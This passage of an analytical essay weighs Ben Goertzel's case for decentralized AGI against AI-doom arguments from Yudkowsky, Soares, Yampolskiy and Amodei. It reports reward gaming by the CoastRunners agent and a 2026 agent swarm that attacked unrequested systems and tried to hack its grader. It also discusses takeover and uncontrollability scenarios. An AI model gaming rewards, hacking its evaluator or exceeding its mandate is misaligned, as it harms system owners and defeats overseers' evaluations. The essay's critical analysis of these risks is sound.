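It isn't clear that decentralization would help with job losses. An AGI that can do an accountant's job puts the accountant out of work whether one company owns it or a million people do. Wider ownership could spread the profits, but mostly to people who hold tokens or have hardware to rent out.

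The claim about many contributors has a bigger weakness. If the code is open, one person can copy the finished AGI and give it whatever goal they like, no matter how many people built it. Having a million people shape the AGI may well keep a single narrow goal out of the shared version, but it doesn't restrict what someone does with a copy.

Goertzel supports the point about inspection by comparing AGI to open-source software, which he says is often safer than closed software. The comparison works well for ordinary code and fairly well for the explicit knowledge in Hyperon, but less well for an LLM, because researchers can't read its billions of weights the way a programmer reads code. In the pods.ee podcast interview *Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET*, he argued that "open source" should cover more than code, and that open weights can still fall short. OmegaClaw relies on an LLM, so much of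 OmegaClaw's behavior would be hard to inspect even if the code around the LLM were open.

### The mindplex

Goertzel hopes that a "mindplex", something halfway between a mind and a society, will emerge after superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, coined the word when Goertzel asked him for a name. People can share thoughts only slowly, through speech and writing, but AIs could exchange parts of their minds directly, so a network of them might understand one another far better than people do. Goertzel also thinks that agents who share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents who compete and keep secrets, which would give the AIs a reason to cooperate.

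Cooperation among AIs might not be good for people, though. Goertzel agreed with Shapira that there could be a "malevolent mindplex". He expects a good one only if the people who build the first AGI give it compassionate goals and it keeps them. A mindplex would also remove one of the usual benefits of decentralization, which is that separate powerful parties can restrain each other. AIs that share their thoughts might all make the same mistake.

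### Objections and replies

Shapira said he couldn't picture how power would stay balanced if many parties had extremely superhuman AI. Later he asked whether one of them might go rogue and leave the others to contain it. Goertzel answered by pointing to the mindplex, then said a rogue system was more likely earlier, between AGI and ASI. But the mindplex doesn't exist yet at that stage, so it can't protect against a rogue system then.

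For the earlier period, he instead asked whether you would be more afraid of varied groups in every country having human-level AGI, or of Trump, Xi and Putin having one each. That is a fair question, and many people would prefer the varied groups, but it leaves open what those groups would do if one of them pulled ahead. The two options also aren't exclusive, since the three governments could run their own AGIs while everyone else used the open one.

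Misuse is a related problem, because a developer who publishes a model can't recall the copies people keep. A later fix protects only those who install it. Goertzel concedes in the OpenBGI essay that open AGI carries risks, but says a rational analysis "pretty quickly" shows that secret AGI in an arms race is much riskier. He doesn't give the analysis there.

His own remarks to Shapira strengthen the objection. He said that even AI below human level could kill everybody, and he worried about the weapons scientists might invent by 2040 with a future version of ChatGPT. If so, the number of people who have such a system without safeguards matters a great deal. ASI:Chain would have one relevant protection, "time locks" that delay changes from taking effect. This would give people time to stop a hostile change, but it could also hold up an emergency repair.

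Who owns an AGI also depends on who can afford to build it. S&P Global (2026) found that investment continued to consolidate around newer infrastructure firms and the companies with the most advanced models. Goertzel told UX Magazine that "the big models are still being built by big tech", which opens its tools in ways that draw developers toward its own products. ASI:Cloud faces the same problem because a network with many owners still needs chips, and The Defiant reported that Nvidia's were sold out through 2026.

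Goertzel says he doesn't need to raise more money than OpenAI or Anthropic. He hopes to attract a community of volunteers, as Linux did, and to use the idle processors that people already own. Linux is an encouraging example for software, but its developers didn't need a data center. Training a large neural network usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and home internet connections are slow. Hyperon might need much less computing power, but Goertzel also told Shapira that his project needs "a lot more compute". He mentioned that his friend Josef Urban can't pay for enough server time for an open project to translate all of mathematics into formal logic, which is a much smaller job than building AGI.

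A few large owners can still dominate a network that has no central owner. Goertzel lists delegated proof of stake among ASI:Chain's democratic features. In this system, token holders assign voting weight to the operators who run the chain. Each holder's weight depends on how many tokens they have, so one rich holder can count for more than thousands of poor ones.

The dispute with Ocean gives an idea of how large a single holding can be. According to Unchained's *Ocean Protocol accused of dumping $120 million in Fetch.ai tokens*, the analytics firm Bubblemaps alleged that Ocean had converted OCEAN into about 286 million FET and sent most of it to an exchange or a private trading firm. CoinDesk's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* page lists a total supply of 2.71 billion FET, so this would be about a tenth of it. The share of votes could be larger, because many holders don't stake.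 Hayes reports about 557 million FET staked on the existing network, so a holder who staked another 286 million would have about a third of the new total staked.

Goertzel wants to prevent capture through structural rules that founders and investors can't undo. In the OpenBGI essay, he writes that any AGI infrastructure a single faction can capture very probably will be captured. That is a good reason to distrust OpenAI's promises, but it applies equally to a blockchain whose votes can be bought.

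### Goertzel's own stake

Goertzel has a direct conflict of interest. He leads SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance and is setting up OpenBGI, and all three would benefit if governments, businesses and investors accepted his argument. He told Shapira that subscriptions to OpenBGI's systems would create "massive token utility". SingularityNET also pays some of its developers from tokens it set aside at the start, so the token's price affects how much work it can fund. CoinMarketCap reported in November 2026 that FET had fallen 32% in thirty days.

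Shapira also asked Goertzel whether he would speed up or slow down AI if a dial changed everyone's pace equally. Goertzel said he would speed it up, partly because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway". Doubling everyone's speed would keep developers in the same order, but it would leave the public half as long to prepare for the job losses he fears. His answer depends on his group being ahead, and OmegaClaw's results so far don't show that it is. In the OpenBGI essay, he says nobody should trust any one party, including him, with the first AGI.

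### What evidence would count

Goertzel's argument about power depends partly on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. If AGI becomes superhuman as quickly as he expects, an open system a year behind would arrive too late to balance the leader's power. A lag of a few weeks would strengthen his argument but also make the misuse objection more urgent.

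Open weights don't show that decentralized development works. *AI Race Heats Up* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and described it as the world's largest open-weight model. Many people can use such a model, but one company decided how to train it and whether to release it.

Stronger evidence would be a model close to the best available, trained on machines with many independent owners at a cost that volunteers or token sales could cover. Goertzel didn't describe one to Shapira, and the ASI Alliance didn't announce one alongside DevNet. Datawallet lists the ASI-1 family of language models among the alliance's products, but those would count only if their training had been spread across independently owned machines.

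Once ASI:Chain is live, outsiders could check how many separate people control most of the staked tokens, and whether the operators can stop a dangerous agent without giving that power to one group. If Goertzel or Fetch.ai opposed a measure, lost the vote and honored the result, that would also be evidence about how the chain is governed.

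## The case against AI doom, and the replies

Spreading AGI among many owners helps only if the owners can get it to do what they want. The doom argument is that they couldn't, and that superintelligent AI built by anything like present methods would probably kill everyone, no matter who owned it. Goertzel has argued against this since at least 2010, mostly in essays and on other people's shows, but the channel's summit recordings also include some of the dispute.

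Goertzel knows his main opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, well. In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's company Webmind and urged the staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about making it safe. A few years later Goertzel became head of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his 2025 essay on the doom argument, Goertzel recalls that while telling Webmind to slow down, Yudkowsky also showed him a programming language Yudkowsky was designing to build AGI himself.

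### The argument for doom

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made their case to a general audience in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who are critics of the book, say it comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for doom. Its argument has four main steps:

1. Developers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behavior scores well.
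2. Many different sets of wants would produce the same behavior in training. They can come apart once the AI is in a new situation or has new powers.
3. A superintelligence could get what it wanted even if people tried to stop it.
4. Almost anything it wanted would take energy and materials, including those that people need to live.

Soares argued on the Clearer Thinking podcast that AIs could kill us without hating us. If they don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, he said, "we tend to die as a side effect".

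The argument depends mostly on its second step, which the book defends by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left many descendants, but people use contraception and invent sweeteners with no calories. Someone who knew only what evolution had rewarded would have struggled to predict either. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson, who had spoken at the Panama summit, paraphrases the book's general claim that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other settings. His title hints at the objection that this reasoning might make any large change in minds look fatal, including changes in our own descendants.

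Lawfare's review calls the book's central thesis unproven because the book doesn't settle how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Goertzel doesn't rely much on the second doubt. When Shapira distinguished whether superintelligence *could* kill everyone from whether it *would*, Goertzel agreed that it could, and that it could probably design swarms of tiny robots to do it. His disagreement with the book is about what an AGI would want.

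He also slightly misstates the book when his essay says it treats beneficial AGI as impossible. As a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay, the book's thesis covers only superintelligence built with something like current techniques. An AGI whose designers had written its goals in explicit logic might fall outside that thesis, but OmegaClaw doesn't, because a conventionally trained LLM does much of its thinking.

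### Yampolskiy and the Istanbul panel

SingularityNET gave Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, a slot at its own summit in Istanbul. He had planned to attend in person, but two of his flights were cancelled, and it then took half an hour to get his video call working. He asked how anyone could expect to control superintelligence when a Zoom call was this hard, according to Mindplex's *Five of the Best* (2025) by David Wood, a host of the London Futurists podcast and a speaker at the summit.

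Yampolskiy argued in his prepared talk that advanced AI would be unexplainable, unpredictable and uncontrollable. He said people wouldn't understand the reasons for its actions, and that predicting everything a smarter agent will do would take an equally smart predictor. He also said no safety system can guarantee error-free operation against an agent that keeps changing itself. According to Mindplex's other report on the summit, he thought people couldn't reliably check safety proofs for such systems or even monitor them, and that better governance wouldn't solve these technical problems. He cited surveys in which only a third of experts believed control was possible.

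The surveys are weak evidence about a machine nobody has built. The point about guarantees is stronger, but it needs another premise. Aircraft makers can't guarantee error-free operation either, and people still fly, partly because investigators learn from each crash. Yampolskiy's conclusion follows if a superintelligence's first serious error could kill everyone before anyone learned from it. That is plausible but unproven for a system that can copy itself and resist repair.

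Wood liked the talk but wanted to raise the easier problem of controlling developers before they create an AGI. Yampolskiy had said that laws haven't stopped people from writing computer viruses. Wood replied that governments never tried very hard, because their spy agencies wanted to use the software flaws that viruses exploit. He was much less impressed by the panel that followed. One speaker suggested simply giving the AI the objective of serving humanity, and Wood objected that nobody knows how to program such an objective into today's dominant kinds of AI.

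In a separate discussion, Wood and Gregory Stock defended the precautionary approach to AGI against Goertzel and the transhumanist philosopher Max More. More's "proactionary" approach counts the harm from delaying a technology as well as the harm from using it. The two sides disagreed less than the format suggests. In his talk on the third day, Stock said that predicting everyone will die is a way of avoiding the subject. He argued that AI won't destroy us because humans and AI will depend on each other, and he worried more that children who grow up with AI will lose some of their individuality.

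Wood (2025) set out his position two weeks after the summit in *An audacious singularity analogy*. He thinks warnings are necessary but that people who hear only "pause" or "sacrifice" will stop listening. He compares AI to energy, where consumers didn't want to give up fossil fuels for the common good but will happily switch once clean power is cheaper. So he wants developers to offer safer kinds of AI that can still cure diseases but have no autonomy, will of their own or hidden workings. Wood admits that the line between safe and dangerous systems is hard to draw.

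Wood lists AI running on Goertzel's planned blockchain among the candidates for safer AI. But Goertzel told Shapira that an AGI should be "motivated and agentic at the core". He also thinks a system confined to answering questions wouldn't stay confined, because somebody would connect it to something else and the combination would start to grow. Their disagreement about whether AI should have goals of its own is deeper than the one about speed. If Goertzel is right that confinement fails, Wood's safer AI is only a temporary measure.

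### Random minds and trained minds

Goertzel's best-known reply to the pessimists is an October 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. In his reconstruction, they argued that an advanced AGI built without a provably "Friendly" design would probably improve itself very quickly and become superhuman. Its design would be among the vast majority of possible designs that don't fit complex and fragile human values well enough to keep people happy or even alive. He thought the reasoning made sense given the premises, but he didn't accept the premises.

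He objects most strongly to the phrase "vast majority". He grants that a mind picked at random from all possible minds probably wouldn't care about humans, but says nobody is going to pick one at random. He told Shapira that a random child wouldn't love him either, but that his own children aren't random. He argues that developers will likewise start from some version of human values and design the system to serve at least some people.

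This is a good answer to an argument that counts possible minds, but it is less effective against the 2025 book, which is about training. A trained AI is far from random, but its developers choose only the test it has to pass, not the wants that lead it to pass. Goertzel calls AIs our "mind children", but we can't tell from that name which wants they will inherit.

A better version of his reply is that LLMs learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, so they already represent ideas like honesty and kindness when developers start training them to behave well. By contrast, our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't make them care about it. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, takes the worry about alien drives seriously but is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about AIs of intermediate ability, which people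 could use to make later systems safe.

The boat-racing game CoastRunners provides a simple example of training gone wrong. OpenAI rewarded an AI agent for its score, expecting it to finish the race. Instead the agent learned to go in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly for points.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a similar but more serious incident in 2026, involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he says similar, less severe incidents have happened at his company.

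Both cases show that training can produce behavior no developer wanted, which counts against the claim in Goertzel's 2025 essay that developers' influence over LLMs hints that "value learning is tractable". But neither case shows that an AI would kill everyone, and a drive for high scores is much less alien than the drives Yudkowsky and Soares imagine.

Goertzel could reply that he expected this. The same essay criticizes systems that pursue narrow rewards and says Hyperon's design makes good outcomes more likely. That defends his plan for AGI but not the AI that companies are building now, which is what the book warns about.

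Amodei's account suggests that the swarm did little damage because its abilities were limited, not because its goals were good. If the risk is low only because AI's abilities are limited, it will not stay low as they grow, and Goertzel expects them to grow very fast.

### Do smarter minds have better values?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any goal. Goertzel called this "a very dishonest and misleading idea" on Shapira's podcast, but then agreed with much of it. Shapira offered him three claims of increasing strength. Goertzel said the first, that at least one possible AI combines great intelligence with terrible values, was probably true. He wasn't sure about the second, that such AIs are common among the possible ones. They agreed that the third, whether we are going to build one, is the question that matters.

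He objects that a mind's goals grow together with the rest of it and aren't a separate part that someone adds. His evidence in the essay is that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and show more warmth, and that humans extend compassion more widely than other mammals because they can better imagine what it is like to be a different creature.

Another explanation for the pattern is that mammals nurse their young and many live in groups, so evolution favored caring about one another. An AI has no such history. Octopuses are clever and mostly solitary, and they are not known for being especially kind. Human compassion may be broad, but humans also run factory farms and have driven other species extinct, sometimes just because they wanted the land.

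Goertzel's evidence from LLMs may even help his opponents. If developers can train the same model to be kinder or crueler without much changing its intelligence, then values and intelligence can vary separately. His own fears about the period before superintelligence also depend on this. He worries about a government's AGI that is brilliant at making one country dominate the rest, but when he argues with Yudkowsky, he calls that combination of intelligence and goals unlikely.

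Goertzel follows the philosopher David Weinbaum, known as Weaver, in describing a mind as a self-organizing system with two drives, one to maintain its boundaries and another to grow beyond what it has been. He prefers this to thinking of intelligence as achieving goals. Shapira argued that AIs will keep getting better at steering the world toward the outcomes they want, and that since we all live on the same "game board", their success could rule out ours. Goertzel found this "childish". He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at every playground game, but that this doesn't summarize what he has achieved in life.

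The example assumes that a superintelligence would care about us, which is what he needs to show. His daughter is safe around a much stronger adult because he loves her, whether or not he likes winning. A superintelligence with no interest in beating us might still want the resources we depend on for something else.

### Raising a good machine

Shapira said that putting care for sentient life near the center of an AI's goals sounded hard. Goertzel, who has five children, compared it to raising a child. He said parents can raise a child to be vicious or loving, and that the loving approach often works, though nothing is certain. Shapira wondered how much of a child's compassion is innate. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is innate, and said designers would have to build it into an AI too.

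His plan starts with a system that has motives at its core and tries to understand itself and others. Its designers would make compassion one of its top-level goals, then raise it by working with it on useful projects in fields like education and healthcare. He doesn't think this is harder than other major engineering projects, such as building a laptop or a bridge. He thinks the difficulty is getting the money.

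Bridge builders can learn from thousands of earlier bridges, but nobody has yet raised an AGI. The comparison with children also leaves out two things that make parenting fairly safe. A newborn already has a brain shaped by millions of years of social life. It also stays weaker than its parents for many years, so they can correct mistakes, whereas Goertzel expects an AGI to outgrow its makers within a year.

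Goertzel's team hadn't tried the recipe when he spoke to Shapira. OmegaClaw had no sophisticated goal system yet, though he expected one by the end of the summer, and the agent was too weak for its mistakes to do much damage. He expected to start experimenting in the autumn with cases where an agent becomes more capable but begins to do "its own thing rather than your thing". Those experiments could teach him a lot about misalignment in weak agents, but not how an agent behaves once it is strong enough to resist correction.

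### Goals that survive self-modification

An AGI that has learned good values from its upbringing might still lose them as it rewrites its own code. Goertzel spent much of 2025 on the mathematics of this problem, and told Shapira that he had reached a "reasonably rigorous" argument using fixed-point theorems.

A fixed point is an input that a function returns unchanged. Here, the function R takes an AI's present goals, g, and returns its goals after a rewrite. If R(g) = g, the rewrite leaves the goals unchanged. But real goals will never match the ideal ones exactly, so it also matters whether rewrites move nearby goals closer to the ideal or further away. In a made-up example, an AI starts 0.1 away from ideal compassion. If each rewrite halves the distance, the AI is about 0.0001 away after ten rewrites. If each rewrite instead increases the distance by a fifth, it is about 0.62 away after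 ten and keeps drifting.

Goertzel describes the first case as a basin, in which a system that starts inside rolls toward the bottom. He wants people to build the first AGI well inside the basin of compassionate systems. When Shapira asked about a company that aimed only for capability and left values neutral, Goertzel said he wouldn't be happy with that because he saw no good reason to start near the edge.

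Goertzel's result holds only if the system is already compassionate, has the right architecture, and is well above human level. It needs to be that capable so that it can simulate how the world would go after a proposed change to its code, and reject changes that would damage its goals. An AGI at about human level couldn't do this well. It could still reason about each change and test it on a copy of itself, as OmegaClaw now does, but Goertzel has no proof that this would be enough. He thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a workable formal model of the human world, without which there is little to prove theorems about.

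He also tried to show that an AI with nasty values would probably become compassionate as it grew. He hasn't succeeded, although he said he would like to believe it.

These concessions matter because the proof does not cover the period Goertzel considers most dangerous, between human-level AGI and superintelligence. The simulation method also seems to work for any goals, so a hostile superintelligence could use it to reject changes that would make it kinder. If Goertzel is right about stability, whatever values the first system has when it becomes superintelligent may be permanent, which makes early mistakes more serious. Shapira raised this worry, and Goertzel answered by explaining why the formal problem is so hard.

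### "π percent"

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. When Shapira asked for his, Goertzel said there was no rational way to estimate it, but that if he had to choose a number it would be π percent, since pi is a nice number. But he thought a figure below 0.01% was optimistic, because nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and warlike leaders make the risk higher than that even without AGI. He added that working out a number wouldn't change anything he does.

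Goertzel argues for building AGI soon partly because humanity may destroy itself without it. Shapira pointed out that AI would be worth a desperate gamble if the chance of some other catastrophe by 2100 were 80%, but that it would make sense to be more careful if the chance were 10%. To simplify, suppose a good AGI would remove all the other dangers. Then building it now improves our chances of survival only if the risk from AGI is lower than the risk from everything else, and waiting could still be better if researchers used the time to make AGI safer. Nobody can put precise numbers into this comparison, but Goertzel already assumes a rough answer when he favors speed.

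Goertzel also has a reason for speed that doesn't depend on extinction. In the 2010 post he wrote that people who hold back beneficial AGI over speculative worries are killing his grandma, because AGI could cure diseases and extend life. If AGI would save lives, more people will die if it is delayed. But a full count of deaths and lives lost must also include everyone an AGI might kill and all the people who would otherwise have been born later.

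### Fear, elites and Amodei's slowdown

Goertzel's last reply is about the effects of the doom argument. In his 2025 essay, he says fear will either drive AGI development underground, to the least scrupulous people, or produce regulations that hand it to a small elite. He had already raised this concern in *Superintelligence* (2015), a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom he reads as arguing for heavy regulation and perhaps for limiting advanced AI work to a small set of government-approved researchers.

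This argument could be correct without making doom any less likely. It also applies better to Bostrom's proposal, as Goertzel describes it, than to that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want nobody, including elites, to build superintelligence with present methods. A ban could still protect a few favored companies or military laboratories, so anyone who supports one needs a plan to prevent that.

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, proposed a slowdown in an essay and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the swarm incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with equally bad goals could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked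 computers.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei didn't propose to stop training models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. But he thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

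Goertzel attacked the essay two days after it appeared. He granted that much of what Amodei and others were saying was reasonable, including that companies were not being careful enough. But he thought their sincere worry was "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and a kind of elitism, and in his title he called the slowdown "precalculatedly abortive".

Goertzel's explanation is mostly psychological. He argues that evolution gave people both selfish and cooperative motives and that large societies put the two in conflict, so people tell themselves flattering stories about why they act. He regards evil as something that happens to a person, company or country when its drives go out of balance, often in a struggle over scarce resources. He says this has happened to him more than once.

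It is fair to question Anthropic's interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf notes that the company was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A leading company has obvious reasons to favor a rule that keeps its rivals behind. But Karpf's conclusion differs from Goertzel's. He doubts that the industry should police itself, but also thinks that an unregulated race among a handful of companies is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Someone who distrusts Amodei can therefore want stronger public regulation instead of faster open development.

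Amodei's motives also have no bearing on whether the agents attacked systems they were never told to attack. Other people can investigate that, and the first step of his plan would make it easier by putting outsiders inside the companies. Goertzel's warning about elites applies better to the second step, under which leading companies would help decide how fast everyone may develop AI. People working on Goertzel's own projects would want a say in those limits, as would people who own no AI company.
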